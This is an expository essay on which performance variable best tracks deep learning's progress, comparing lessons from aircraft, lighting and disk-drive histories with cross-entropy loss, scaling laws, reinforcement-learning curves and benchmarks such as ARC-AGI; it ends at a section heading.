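# Choosing the performance variable for deep learning's technological trajectory

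## What a technological trajectory is, and what makes a good variable for it

A technological trajectory is the path along which a technology improves while its developers keep to one general way of building it. Economists and historians have traced such paths for aircraft, microprocessors, farm equipment and disk drives. They usually pick a performance variable, which is a measurable quantity such as cruising speed or the number of transistors on a chip, and follow it over the years.

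Deep learning is a way of making software in which developers adjust a large network of simple numerical units, by correcting it repeatedly on large amounts of data, until it does a task well. It underlies current chatbots, coding assistants and image generators. People who want to know how fast it is improving have four main quantities to choose from: how well a model predicts text, how it scores on sets of test problems, how long a job it can finish, and how much a finished job costs. They can easily make this choice without noticing, by starting to argue about whether progress is fast or slow from whatever chart they have.

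Innovation economists faced the same difficulty decades ago with physical products. They defined a trajectory in enough detail to help decide which quantities are worth plotting.

### Paradigms, trajectories and trade-offs

The term "technological trajectory" comes from the economist Giovanni Dosi's *Technological paradigms and technological trajectories* (1982), which took the word "paradigm" from Thomas Kuhn's account of science and applied it to engineering. A technological paradigm is a shared model of which problems a technology should solve and by what methods. A trajectory is the path of improvement within a paradigm.

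*Technological paradigms, patterns of learning and development* (Cimoli and Dosi, 1995) later described what a paradigm contains. It includes knowledge, much of it tacit and held in the habits of people and firms rather than written down, and shared rules of thumb for how to do things and improve them. It also usually includes a basic model of the product, which everyone in the field keeps modifying. For an American airliner designer in 1940, that model was an all-metal monoplane with wing-mounted piston engines, and the remaining questions were how much bigger and faster to make it.

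If this picture is right, improvement should follow regular paths that survive changes in prices and markets but break when the underlying knowledge changes. Dosi, Orsenigo and Sylos Labini (2002), in *Technology and the Economy*, give Moore's law as the most famous example, by which they mean steady exponential growth in both transistors per chip and clock speed. Clock speed flattened out a few years later while transistor counts kept rising, so whether the trajectory continued depends on which variable one plots. Dosi et al. also concede that how far the idea holds is mainly an empirical question, and the evidence is uneven. Frenken and Leydesdorff (2010), in *Scaling Trajectories in Civil Aircraft (1913-1997)*, found two clear cycles of experiment and consolidation in 143 civil aircraft designs, one for piston propellers and one for turbofans, but no such cycle in 180 helicopters. They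 also found that one firm can follow a trajectory long before the rest of its industry does. Boeing brought out its 707 in 1957, and the industry took about thirty years to converge on a common way of scaling turbofan aircraft.

Dosi thought of a trajectory as movement in several trade-offs at once. In aircraft, for example, flying faster burns more fuel, which leaves less for distance. The French Caravelle of 1955 could fly at more than 775 kilometers per hour, but its range was only 1,740 kilometers, barely more than that of a propeller airliner from the 1930s. Frenken and Leydesdorff give this short range as part of the reason it failed in the market. A chart of speed alone would leave out that weakness and show the Caravelle as a great success.

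Progress in Dosi's sense is an improvement in the trade-off itself, such as more speed at the same range or the same range from less fuel. The best combinations attainable at a given date form the trade-off surface. A designer who gives up range to gain speed moves along that surface. The technology advances when the surface moves outward and designers can build combinations that nobody could build before. A performance variable measures this outward movement in only one direction.

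### Three sets of characteristics, worked through on an aircraft

*A theoretical approach to the construction of technological output indicators* (Saviotti and Metcalfe, 1984) provides a way to sort the quantities. It describes a product as three sets of characteristics with a mapping between them. Technical characteristics are features of how the product is built or works inside. Service characteristics are what it does for its user. Process characteristics describe how it is made.

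Frenken and Leydesdorff separate technical from service characteristics by asking who acts on the quantity. Producers manipulate technical characteristics directly, and buyers weigh service characteristics when they decide what to purchase. Their figures for the Douglas DC3, the propeller airliner that opened up a mass market for air travel in the mid-1930s, look like this:

| Characteristic | Kind | Douglas DC3 |
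|---|---|---|
| Engine power | technical | 1,636 kW |
| Wingspan | technical | 28.96 m |
| Fuselage length | technical | 19.63 m |
| Take-off weight | service | 12,701 kg |
| Speed | service | 274 km/h |
| Range | service | 1,650 km |

An airline wants to deliver passengers over a certain distance in a certain time, and wingspan matters to it only as a means to that end. Designers cannot set a range of 1,650 kilometers directly. They choose an engine, a wing and a fuselage, which together determine the range. A stronger engine lifts more weight and pushes the aircraft faster, but it also burns more fuel, which shortens the range and raises the airline's costs. Each technical choice therefore improves some services and worsens others, and each service depends on several technical choices. Because of this mapping, an engine with twice the power does not necessarily make a more useful aircraft.

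The table omits process characteristics. Douglas built more than 10,000 DC3s, counting military versions, and production costs fell quickly as the company gained experience. An aircraft can therefore become better value every year without any change in the table's six rows.

The Douglas propeller aircraft that followed the DC3 changed in different ways. The DC4 was a larger DC3 and the DC5 a smaller one. The DC6 had a pressurized cabin, which let it fly higher and therefore faster than the DC4. The DC7 stood out for its range. Between the DC3 of 1936 and the DC7 of 1956, speed doubled, while take-off weight and range grew fivefold. Speed therefore grew about 3.5 percent a year and range more than 8 percent, within the same company, paradigm and twenty years. Anyone plotting take-off weight by model would also have to explain the DC5, which looks like a step backward but was built for a different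 job.

Frenken and Leydesdorff avoided the choice by using all six quantities. For each aircraft, they computed the thirty ratios between pairs of characteristics (power to wingspan, weight to length and so on) and divided each ratio by the sum of all thirty to get shares that add up to one. They compared two aircraft with the formula I = Σ q log₂(q/p), where p is the older design's shares and q is the newer one's. The result is zero when every ratio has stayed the same, in which case the new aircraft is the old one scaled up or down.

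They used this distance to look for designs that had changed the direction of a series. For three successive aircraft A, B and C, B counts as a critical transition if the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C is less than the direct distance from A to C. Of the nine sequences they tested from the DC3 onward, only the sequence DC7, DC8, DC9 met this condition. Douglas switched from propellers to turbofans with the DC8, and this change of paradigm was visible in the ratios.

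The method's results depend on the choice of units, though, which is a problem for anyone who combines several quantities into one. Take-off weight in kilograms is a large number, so the five ratios with weight in the numerator make up 78 percent of the DC3's total. If the same weight is in tonnes, they make up about 0.2 percent. The thirty shares and the distances between designs are then quite different, even though the aircraft hasn't changed. Frenken and Leydesdorff acknowledge that sorting characteristics into technical and service ones can also be awkward. They list take-off weight as a service characteristic, but it is surely also a fact about how the aircraft is built.

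### The price of light

How far a technology seems to have advanced can depend on whether one measures the service it provides or the means of providing it. The economist William Nordhaus showed this with artificial light, which he chose because the service, illumination, has stayed the same for millennia while nearly everything that delivers it has changed.

Conventional price indexes track the prices of goods. Statisticians record the price of lamp oil, later the price of electricity, and splice the series together. Suppose a household spends a dollar an evening on lamp oil, then switches to electric lighting that costs the same but gives fifty times as much light. An index of lighting goods would stay flat even though the price of light had fallen by 98 percent.

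Nordhaus (1996), in *Do Real-Output and Real-Wage Measures Capture Reality?*, therefore built a price series for light itself, going back to Babylonian times. The natural unit is the lumen-hour, light output multiplied by time. According to the BBC's *Why the falling cost of light matters*, a candle gives off 13 lumens and a typical modern bulb almost a hundred times that. Gathering and chopping firewood for ten hours a day over six days would yield 1,000 lumen-hours. A candle would have to burn for about 77 hours to give the same amount of light, and the bulb would take less than one.

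Nordhaus found that, compared with the series for light itself, traditional price indexes overstate the growth of prices since the beginning of the nineteenth century by a factor of between 900 and 1,600. Because the error compounds, even the higher factor comes to only about 4 percent a year when spread evenly over some 190 years, which is easy to miss in any single year.

*Seven centuries of energy services*, a history of lighting in the United Kingdom, also gives figures for quantities. By 2000, light cost less than one three-thousandth of what it had in 1800, and the average person used 6,500 times as much of it, while GDP per head had grown fifteenfold. Spending on light per person, which is price times quantity, had therefore at most a little more than doubled. An economist who tracked only spending would have missed how much lighting had changed.

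Lighting is an unusually easy case because few technologies provide a service that changes so little. A lumen-hour is the same quantity whether it comes from a candle or a bulb, and people have always wanted light. The unit leaves out some differences, such as the smoke and dripping wax that electric light avoids, but most of them favor the newer product, so the real gain is, if anything, larger than the measured one.

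### Disk drives and the changing customer

Computer disk drives kept attracting new buyers who wanted something different from what earlier buyers had wanted. Christensen (2010), in *The Rigid Disk Drive Industry*, a history first published in 1993, applied Dosi's idea of a trajectory to storage capacity.

The industry's drives shrank in steps, from disks 14 inches across to 8, 5.25, 3.5 and 2.5 inches. Each step rearranged familiar parts but kept the principle of magnetic recording on a spinning disk. For example, a typical 8-inch drive had a 110-volt motor in the corner that turned the disks through pulleys and a belt, while the 5.25-inch drive had a flat 12-volt motor underneath the spindle.

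Christensen drew two sets of lines. For demand, he recorded how much disk capacity came with the median-priced computer in each class each year. For supply, he averaged the capacity of all the drives that manufacturers introduced each year in each size. The supply lines for 8-, 5.25- and 3.5-inch drives ran parallel, and he thought this was probably because assemblers of all three sizes could use the same improving components.

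The leading drive makers developed new components aggressively because their leading customers needed the performance those components offered. Smaller drives looked poor by those customers' standards. But desktop computer makers needed a drive that fit inside the machine, so size mattered more to them than capacity. New firms sold small drives into these emerging markets, and the drives improved rapidly until they were good enough for the established customers too. The newcomers then pushed out most of the integrated companies that had founded the industry. Quantum, one of the most successful makers of 8-inch drives, missed the 5.25-inch generation almost completely. Seagate had done well with 5.25-inch drives for desktop machines, but by 1993 it was a weak third in personal computing behind two makers of 3.5-inch drives, one of them a rebuilt Quantum.

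Christensen found no statistically significant difference between newcomers and established firms in how much performance they got out of the same components, so bad engineering does not seem to be the explanation. The established firms were good at improving the characteristic they had settled on.

His figures also show that joining different products into one curve can overstate how fast each of them improved. Across the whole industry, prices fell unusually fast as output accumulated. Within each of two designs, the older removable disk packs and the sealed "Winchester" drives that succeeded them, the decline was more ordinary, with each doubling of cumulative output bringing the cost down to about 70 percent of its previous level. Part of the difference seems to have come from buyers switching to Winchester drives between 1980 and 1985, since these typically cost 30 percent less per megabyte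 at equal capacity.

### Six tests for a performance variable

The three histories suggest six questions to ask of any quantity that someone proposes to plot as a trajectory.

1. Do the paradigm's engineers steer by it? A trajectory is the path of what a community is trying to improve, so the variable should be something its members design toward and count as success. A quantity nobody aims at can rise for years as a by-product and then stop for reasons that have little to do with the technology.

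2. Do users value it? Range passes and wingspan fails. The answer depends on which users one has in mind, as the drive makers discovered.

3. Does it compare products across generations? The lumen-hour does, and the price of a lamp does not. If analysts have to redefine a variable whenever a new kind of product arrives, the joins can produce a trend of their own.

4. Do its units support the claim? Some numbers give only an order. The finishing places in a race show who was faster but not by how much. Temperatures in Celsius give differences too: the step from 10 to 20 degrees equals the step from 20 to 30, but 20 degrees is not twice as warm as 10, because the zero is arbitrary. Kilometers per hour have a true zero and support ratios. "Better than last year's model" needs only an order, "improved more this year than last" needs differences, and "doubles every year" needs ratios. An index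 whose verdict changes when someone swaps kilograms for tonnes supports less than it appears to.

5. Does it have room left? Propellers work badly as an aircraft nears the speed of sound, so propeller technology ran into a limit. The scale of speed did not end there, and the gains from jets showed up on it. Had analysts scored aircraft by the share of American cities within reach of New York, every long-range design would have earned full marks, and the chart would have gone flat while aircraft kept improving.

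6. Are the resources stated? An aircraft that gains speed by burning twice the fuel may only have moved along the trade-off surface. Without the fuel, the money or the labor alongside the performance figure, a reader cannot tell a better technology from a larger budget.

It is hard to find a variable that passes every test. Makers of tallow candles did not use lumens to guide their work. Disk-drive engineers did use megabytes per drive, but it turned out not to be what the next customers cared about most. The tests also conflict, since engineers tend to work on internal quantities that they can measure daily and that users never see. A variable that fails one test can still suit a claim that does not depend on that test. A history of living standards needs a variable that reflects what users care about. A forecaster who wants to know what engineers will achieve next year may do better with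 the measure the engineers use.

### The parts of a deep learning system

Applying the tests to deep learning requires a few terms. A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Training adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers inside it, so that it does better on examples. The first stage, pretraining, uses very large collections of text, and each adjustment raises the probability that the model gives to the tokens that actually came next. Compute is the amount of arithmetic used to train a model or to run a finished one.

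After pretraining, a model continues text, so it may well respond to a question with a list of further questions. Developers therefore give it more training, called post-training, using examples of good answers, people's judgments about which of two answers is better, and problems where a program can check the result and reward success. Post-training can make a model far more useful without making it better at predicting ordinary text.

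An agent is a model running in a loop with tools. It issues a command, such as searching a file or running a program, receives the result, and continues until it finishes the job or uses up its allowance. Its success depends on the model, the software around it and how much compute the operator lets it use. Many models also write out long reasoning before they answer, and more of it often helps. One model can therefore have several levels of performance at different prices, much as one aircraft can carry more passengers if it takes on less fuel and flies a shorter route. A frontier model is among the most capable at a given date.

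### Where the four candidates belong

Cross-entropy loss is the average penalty a language model receives based on the probability it gave to the text that came next, and lower is better. It is a technical characteristic, though a less direct one than wingspan, because it results from developers' choices of network size and amount of data. Engineers use it to guide pretraining, but customers do not ask for it.

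Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, fall between the technical and the service side. A score reflects what a model can do on tasks and under conditions that the test's designers chose, much as a car's official fuel consumption comes from a standard test cycle. The same is true of a composite capability index, which fits one scale to many benchmarks.

An AI's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the AI completes with a stated probability, usually 50 or 80 percent. It is meant as a service characteristic and is AI's closest equivalent to an aircraft's range, although the tasks used to measure it again come from a test.

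Cost per task relates a service to the money spent on it, as Nordhaus's measure of the price of light does. It has two versions. The fixed-performance price is the lowest price at a given date for reaching a set level of performance. The cost per success is the expected total spending per correctly finished task, including failed attempts and checking. Both require holding the service constant, which is harder for office work than for light because office work varies much more.

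None of the four describes how developers make a model. Training compute, data and training methods are process characteristics, like the Douglas assembly line. A plot of training compute over time shows an input, as a plot of Douglas's aluminum purchases would.

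## Measuring progress by cross-entropy loss

Pretraining works by lowering a model's cross-entropy loss, its average penalty for mispredicting text. Engineers can compute it for both tiny experimental networks and the largest models, and it changes so regularly with model size that they use the losses of small models to forecast those of large ones. Much of the belief that deep learning improves steadily comes from plots of this loss.

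### From probabilities to a loss

For a text of T tokens, the loss is

L = −(1/T) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where p is the probability the model gave to token number t after reading all the tokens before it. A token that the model was certain of costs nothing, and the penalty grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

Suppose a test text contains the sentence "Once the kettle had boiled, she made some tea," and each of the last three words is one token. Given the text before each word, a model assigns a probability of 1/8 to "made," 1/4 to "some" and 1/2 to "tea." With base-2 logarithms, the penalties are 3, 2 and 1 bits, and the loss is their average, 2 bits per token. With natural logarithms, the loss is about 1.39 nats per token, because one bit is about 0.69 nats.

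On average the model was as unsure as if it had been picking among four equally likely tokens. Researchers call that number the perplexity.

Even a perfect model could not bring the loss to zero, because the preceding words don't always determine the next one. For example, a sentence may leave open whether someone made coffee or something else. This remaining uncertainty, the entropy of the text, sets a lower bound on the loss that nobody can observe directly.

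### Two scaling laws

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained networks ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion on web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The loss followed power laws, meaning that each doubling of a given input multiplied the loss by the same factor. The exponents were 0.076 for parameters, 0.095 for training tokens and 0.050 for compute, when nothing else limited the model. Doubling the parameters multiplied the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95. Their formulas allow the loss to approach zero, although they expected the curves to flatten before that.

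Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, put the floor in. They trained more than 400 models, the largest with over 16 billion parameters, and fitted

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 1.69 nats are their estimate of the entropy of the text. The term with N is the penalty for using a network of limited size, and the term with D is the penalty for training it on limited data. Those two penalties together make up the reducible loss, the part that more parameters or data could still remove.

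On Kaplan's figures, a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times the data. Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. They attributed part of the disagreement to the earlier group's use of one training length and schedule for every model. To test their finding, they trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, on the same compute as the earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tasks, so a trajectory based on parameter count would have shown a fourfold decline when performance had improved.

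### How large is a hundredfold step?

Take Chinchilla and multiply both its parameters and its training tokens by ten. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D operations, so it rises a hundredfold. Hoffmann's published constants then give these results:

| Quantity | Chinchilla | Ten times both | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute (operations) | 5.9 × 10²³ | 5.9 × 10²⁵ | 100 times |
| Total loss (nats per token) | 1.94 | 1.81 | down 6% |
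| Perplexity | 6.9 | 6.1 | down 12% |
| Reducible loss (nats per token) | 0.25 | 0.12 | down 50% |

Someone who has chosen loss as the performance variable still has to decide whether to plot total loss or only the avoidable part. The same hundredfold increase in compute can reduce total loss by 6 percent and avoidable loss by half.

Reducible loss seems the fairer choice, since it excludes the loss that even a perfect model would have. But that floor has to be estimated, and Hoffmann's estimate was off. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered the data for 240 of the training runs from the colors of the dots in a published graph, repeated the fit, and got a floor of 1.82 instead of 1.69. The original fitting program had stopped too early because it averaged the errors instead of summing them, and rounding the exponents for publication added further error.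 The original confidence interval was also so narrow that it would have taken some 600,000 training runs to justify. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026), which recovered data from the same paper's graphs by another method, confirmed that the interval should be wider and did not overturn the finding that model size and data should grow together.

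With the corrected constants, Chinchilla's total loss rises slightly, from 1.94 to 1.97, while its reducible loss falls from 0.25 to 0.16. The hundredfold step now cuts total loss by 4.4 percent and reducible loss by 56 percent, so the correction makes progress look slower on the plot of total loss but faster on the plot of reducible loss.

### Why engineers steer by it

Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), a technical report on a reasoning model, describes how a laboratory uses loss from day to day. The team keeps nearly 40 collections of text out of training, including private code, worked solutions to math problems and trivia, and measures the loss on each. During pretraining it prefers this to counting correct answers, because an answer can be marked wrong when the model has not yet learned how multiple-choice questions work or did not put its result in the required box. Loss avoids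 much of this trouble because the model predicts each step from the true text before it, so one odd formatting choice does not affect everything that follows. Loss also registers small improvements in the probability the model gives to the true text.

The team then converts loss into compute. It fits a curve relating loss to compute for its existing design at several sizes, then uses the curve to estimate how much compute that design would have needed to match a new design's loss. Dividing that estimate by the compute the new design used gives an "efficiency gain." A gain of 1.3 means the old design would have needed 30 percent more compute. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) also reports pretraining progress in terms of compute, stating that the new model needs less than a tenth of the compute that its predecessor, Llama 4 Maverick, needed for the same capabilities.

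Even here, the result depends on which training resource is counted. When Microsoft AI counted arithmetic operations, one alternative network layout scored 1.03, slightly better than the existing design. When it counted training time, the same layout scored 0.82, clearly worse, because the layout made poorer use of the chips.

Developers can also forecast a run's final loss before they pay for the run. According to FriendliAI's *About Delphi*, which describes an open set of models from the Marin team, the team published a forecast in advance for a model with 25 billion parameters. The forecast used 300 times less compute than the run and came within 0.2 percent of the final loss. On Hoffmann's curve, a 0.2 percent difference in loss corresponds to roughly a tenth of the run's compute.

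Other forecasts are less reliable. *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) took four sets of training runs from the literature and searched for curves that fitted the data at least as well as the standard method's curve. When extended to 300 times the largest run's compute, the most extreme curves differed by factors of 14 to 146 in the compute needed to reach a given loss. Some of that spread arose because the standard method failed to find the best fit. But on synthetic data, two curves within 1 percent of the best possible fit still differed by a factor of about 75.

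Because the curves are flat, loss can be very predictable while the compute needed to reach a given loss is very uncertain. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* reports that changing only the random seed can shift the loss by up to 4 percent. On Hoffmann's curve, lowering Chinchilla's loss by 4 percent would take about twelve times the compute. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) notes that estimating the floor adds further uncertainty, because a higher floor combined with a steeper slope can fit the data similarly well.

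Researchers are still looking for a better formula. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that Hoffmann's formula predicts large runs less accurately the further they lie beyond the runs used to fit it. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) also reports that there is no settled explanation of why loss should follow a power law. Marin's forecast is good evidence that careful extrapolation can work within one family of models, but it doesn't guarantee that the next family will follow the same curve.

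### Where loss stops being comparable

Plotting the loss of every frontier model since 2020 is difficult because loss per token depends on where the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, makes its cuts. If it treated "some tea" as one token, the 6 bits of penalty in the kettle example would fall on two tokens, and the loss would be 3 bits per token with no change in the model's predictions. Kaplan and colleagues warned that, for this reason, some of their constants had no fundamental meaning.

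Dividing the total loss by the number of bytes in the text solves that problem. The three words and the spaces before them take up 14 bytes, so both tokenizers give 0.43 bits per byte. Microsoft AI used this unit to compare six pretrained models on four private collections of text. The models ranked in the same order on all four, but the gaps between them varied. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's loss was 7 percent lower than Gemma 4's on code and 11 percent lower on math. The gap between two models should therefore be reported with the text it was measured on.

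Microsoft AI's comparison covered only models whose parameters it could download, plus its own, because most companies that sell access to a model do not let outsiders measure its loss. Leading laboratories seldom publish their losses either. Meta, for example, reported a ratio of compute but no loss. An outside analyst therefore cannot plot the frontier by loss, however useful that measure is to people inside the companies.

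### Gains that loss does not register

Reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that rewards successful answers, can improve a model's math without improving its predictions of ordinary web pages, which contain plenty of text unlike the answers it rewards. Cross-entropy loss also doesn't measure gains from longer reasoning, because the test supplies the text so far and scores the model's prediction of the next token without letting the model write thousands of tokens of reasoning first.

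These omissions have become more serious as developers have used more compute for reinforcement learning. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) puts reinforcement learning compute at 3.75 percent of pretraining compute for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, and cites a more than tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute between OpenAI's o1 and o3.

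Loss still carries some information about the finished product. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, pretrained small language models on human chess games and then rewarded them for solving chess puzzles. For a given amount of reinforcement learning, the pretraining loss predicted the final success rate well. A smaller check in mathematics pointed the same way, with longer-pretrained versions of one model ending higher and improving faster. So a lower loss is a better starting point. (How loss translates into success on particular tasks is a separate problem, and it matters a great deal for whether progress looks smooth or sudden.)

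But a chart can easily leave out the condition "for a given amount of reinforcement learning." In the smallest chess model that Shen and colleagues examined this way, the best share of compute for reinforcement learning rose from 5 percent to 32 percent as total compute grew. If large developers also raise this share as their compute grows, models with equal loss may differ more and more in what they can do.

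### Scaling curves for reinforcement learning

Khatri and colleagues proposed a curve for this later stage. They used more than 400,000 hours of computing on graphics processors to compare training methods, mostly on math problems with checkable answers. Their measure was the pass rate on 1,000 problems held out of training, averaged over 16 attempts at each. They fitted

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

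where C is reinforcement learning compute, R₀ is the pass rate at the start and A is the ceiling that the method approaches with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the run has made half of its eventual gain, and B controls how steeply the curve climbs. With B equal to 2, close to the value for their best method, a run has made 80 percent of its gain at twice C_mid and 94 percent at four times C_mid.

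The setting with the higher ceiling can have the less steep curve. Letting a model write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed its early progress but raised its ceiling, so anyone comparing the two settings after a short run would have picked the wrong one. Using more precise arithmetic in one part of the network raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, which is more than the error of about 0.02 that repeated runs suggested. For their largest run, Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 hours and extended it to 100,000, and the model's later results followed it closely.

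That is only a doubling, though, compared with Marin's factor of 300. Interconnects' *How to scale RL* describes such curves as "very far" from the pretraining laws in what they explain. Each curve applies to one starting model and one set of training problems. Its vertical axis is the pass rate on those problems, so 0.61 for one company's model does not necessarily represent the same performance as 0.61 for another's.

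Shen and colleagues point out that the ceiling can be estimated reliably only from runs that last long enough to level off, and most do not. They instead fitted a straight line, in which each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. Microsoft AI and Meta also describe their reinforcement learning gains as log-linear. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) tried both shapes and found that each fitted the observed range almost perfectly. Extrapolations were accurate up to about twice the compute in math and were less reliable in coding and planning. A pass rate cannot exceed 100 percent, so the straight line must bend eventually, but these data don't show where.

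A different performance measure may help. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) found that average reward moved unevenly as compute grew, while an Elo rating, a scale borrowed from chess, rose steadily enough to extrapolate a hundredfold. Reinforcement learning curves are useful when a laboratory is choosing between two training methods, but they don't yet provide a common scale for plotting the field's progress.

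### The scaling paradox

The philosopher Toby Ord thinks people have drawn the wrong lesson from the smooth loss curves. In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), he starts from Kaplan's exponent for compute, 0.050. If loss falls as the twentieth root of compute, halving the loss takes 2²⁰, or about a million, times as much compute. This is hard to see in Kaplan's graphs because both axes are logarithmic and the vertical one covers a much smaller range. Ord concludes that the laws are proof of "poor but predictable scaling." He thinks better algorithms do not solve the problem, since they reduce the compute needed by some factor but do not change the exponent.

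The arithmetic is right, but halving total loss is an odd goal. On Hoffmann's constants, no amount of compute could halve Chinchilla's loss of 1.94, because half of that is 0.97 and the floor is 1.69. Each halving of the reducible loss, the part above the floor, takes about a hundred times the compute, which is still a large increase but far smaller than a factor of a million. Ord notes that Hoffmann's curve bends away from a power law and counts this as even worse scaling. But a floor would produce that bend even if the model were learning everything there was to learn.

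Ord himself offers another reply, that a model's value may grow much faster than its loss falls. A small technical improvement could be very valuable if it lets a system take over a job. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* adds that poor returns may be worth paying for if there are thresholds, such as when a $100,000 query solves a research problem that a $100 query cannot. Value can also grow more slowly than technical performance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites GPT-4.5, released in early 2025, which OpenAI discontinued even though its technical gains were in line with the scaling laws. Loss does not measure what users would pay, so it cannot settle this part of the argument.

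A more basic problem with using the paradox to plot a trajectory is that a scaling law describes what a developer gets by using more compute with the methods of a given date. In Dosi's terms, that is movement along the trade-off surface. The trajectory is the movement of the whole curve as the technology advances and the same loss takes less compute. Ord's exponent measures the curve's slope, so it doesn't capture this movement. He cites an estimate from the research group Epoch AI that algorithmic improvements cut the compute required to about a third each year. At that rate, a little over four years of improvements would match the hundredfold step in the table with no increase in compute. Ord grants that progress over time has been impressive even if progress per unit of compute has not.

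### Loss against the six tests

Engineers use cross-entropy loss to guide their work, at least during pretraining. In reinforcement learning they watch pass rates, so a chart of loss tracks only part of what the field is now trying to improve. Users value what a model can do for them rather than its loss.

Cross-entropy loss works well for comparing generations of models if the analyst measures all of them on the same unseen text and divides each model's total loss by the number of bytes in that text. Few analysts can do this for the leading commercial systems, and the comparison makes most sense for models that have had no post-training.

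Cross-entropy loss has better units than most alternatives. Nats have a true zero, so a 6 percent fall in total loss is meaningful, but a 50 percent fall in reducible loss is meaningful only when reported with the assumed floor. Loss can still fall before it reaches that floor, but successive improvements shrink, and a real improvement can be smaller than the variation between two training runs.

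Unlike many charts of AI progress, scaling studies usually report training compute alongside loss, but they often leave out the cost of running the finished model. Microsoft AI trained a smaller main model on far more data than would minimize loss for the compute used, because smaller models are cheaper to run. On a chart of loss against training compute, that model would look worse than a larger one trained on less data with the same compute.

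## Measuring progress by benchmark scores and composite indexes

Outsiders can rarely measure the loss of a commercial model, but anyone who can send it questions can run a benchmark on it. Most public charts of AI progress therefore plot benchmark scores. A score is also closer to what users want than loss is, since a model that solves more programming problems can probably do more programming work for them.

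It is difficult to track progress with one benchmark for several years because benchmarks saturate, meaning that the best models get nearly everything right and the score can hardly rise. Epoch AI, which maintains a large collection of benchmark results, finds that this tends to happen within one to three years.

### Floors and ceilings

Epoch AI's data include three math benchmarks of very different difficulty. GSM8K consists of grade-school word problems, OTIS Mock AIME imitates a competition for strong high school students, and FrontierMath contains problems meant to challenge professional mathematicians. A dash means the data include no score.

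| Model | GSM8K | OTIS Mock AIME | FrontierMath |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B (February 2023) | 54% | – | – |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 92% | 1% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | – | 7% | 1% |
| o3, high reasoning (April 2025) | – | 84% | 10% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning (August 2025) | – | 91% | 27% |

Each benchmark is informative only while models score in the middle of its range. GSM8K had almost no room left for improvement after GPT-4, and FrontierMath registered almost no progress before 2025. An analyst using only the competition problems would see a gain of 6 points between GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then 77 points in the following ten months.

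The floor isn't always zero, either. A model that guesses at random on four-option questions will get about 25 percent of them right.

### ARC-AGI from under 1 percent to 100

ARC-AGI is a series of puzzle benchmarks devised by François Chollet and run by a nonprofit, the ARC Prize Foundation. Its tasks are meant to be easy for people and hard for AI. In the first two versions, the solver studies a few pairs of colored grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Two people scored 97 and 98 percent on the first version's private tasks, according to the technical report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). In the second version, each task was solved by at least two untrained members of the public.

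In December 2025, the best commercial model that ARC Prize (2025) had verified scored 37.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2. The winner of that year's open competition, for programs that run offline, reached 24 percent. A year later the winner scored 91.25 percent (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*), which nearly saturated the benchmark.

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, uses small games with no instructions. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 colored cells and a list of permitted actions, and has to discover what the actions do and how to win. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that the score compares the number of actions a model needs on each level with the number a person needs on a first attempt. A score of 100 percent means the model finished every level in no more actions than the human baseline.

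The best verified model scored 0.51 percent on ARC-AGI-3 at the benchmark's launch. Two later models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, also scored below 1 percent, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*, so the benchmark could hardly distinguish between them. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.78 percent in July. Then ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on the standard test setup and 99.9 percent on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. In November, its successor GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100 percent, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026), which also reports users' complaints about the model's faults. That score was again on the adapted setup. On the standard setup, the model scored 70.3 percent, according to an ARC Prize result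 quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

The benchmark caps scores at human performance, which GPT-6 Astra had already surpassed. ARC Prize set the human baseline by testing about 500 members of the public and taking the median number of actions among those who finished each level. With the adapted setup and maximum reasoning, Astra beat that baseline on 96 percent of levels, used about half as many actions on average, and scored 98.6 percent. A future model that needed only a tenth as many actions as a person could therefore gain at most 1.4 points.

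### One model on two setups

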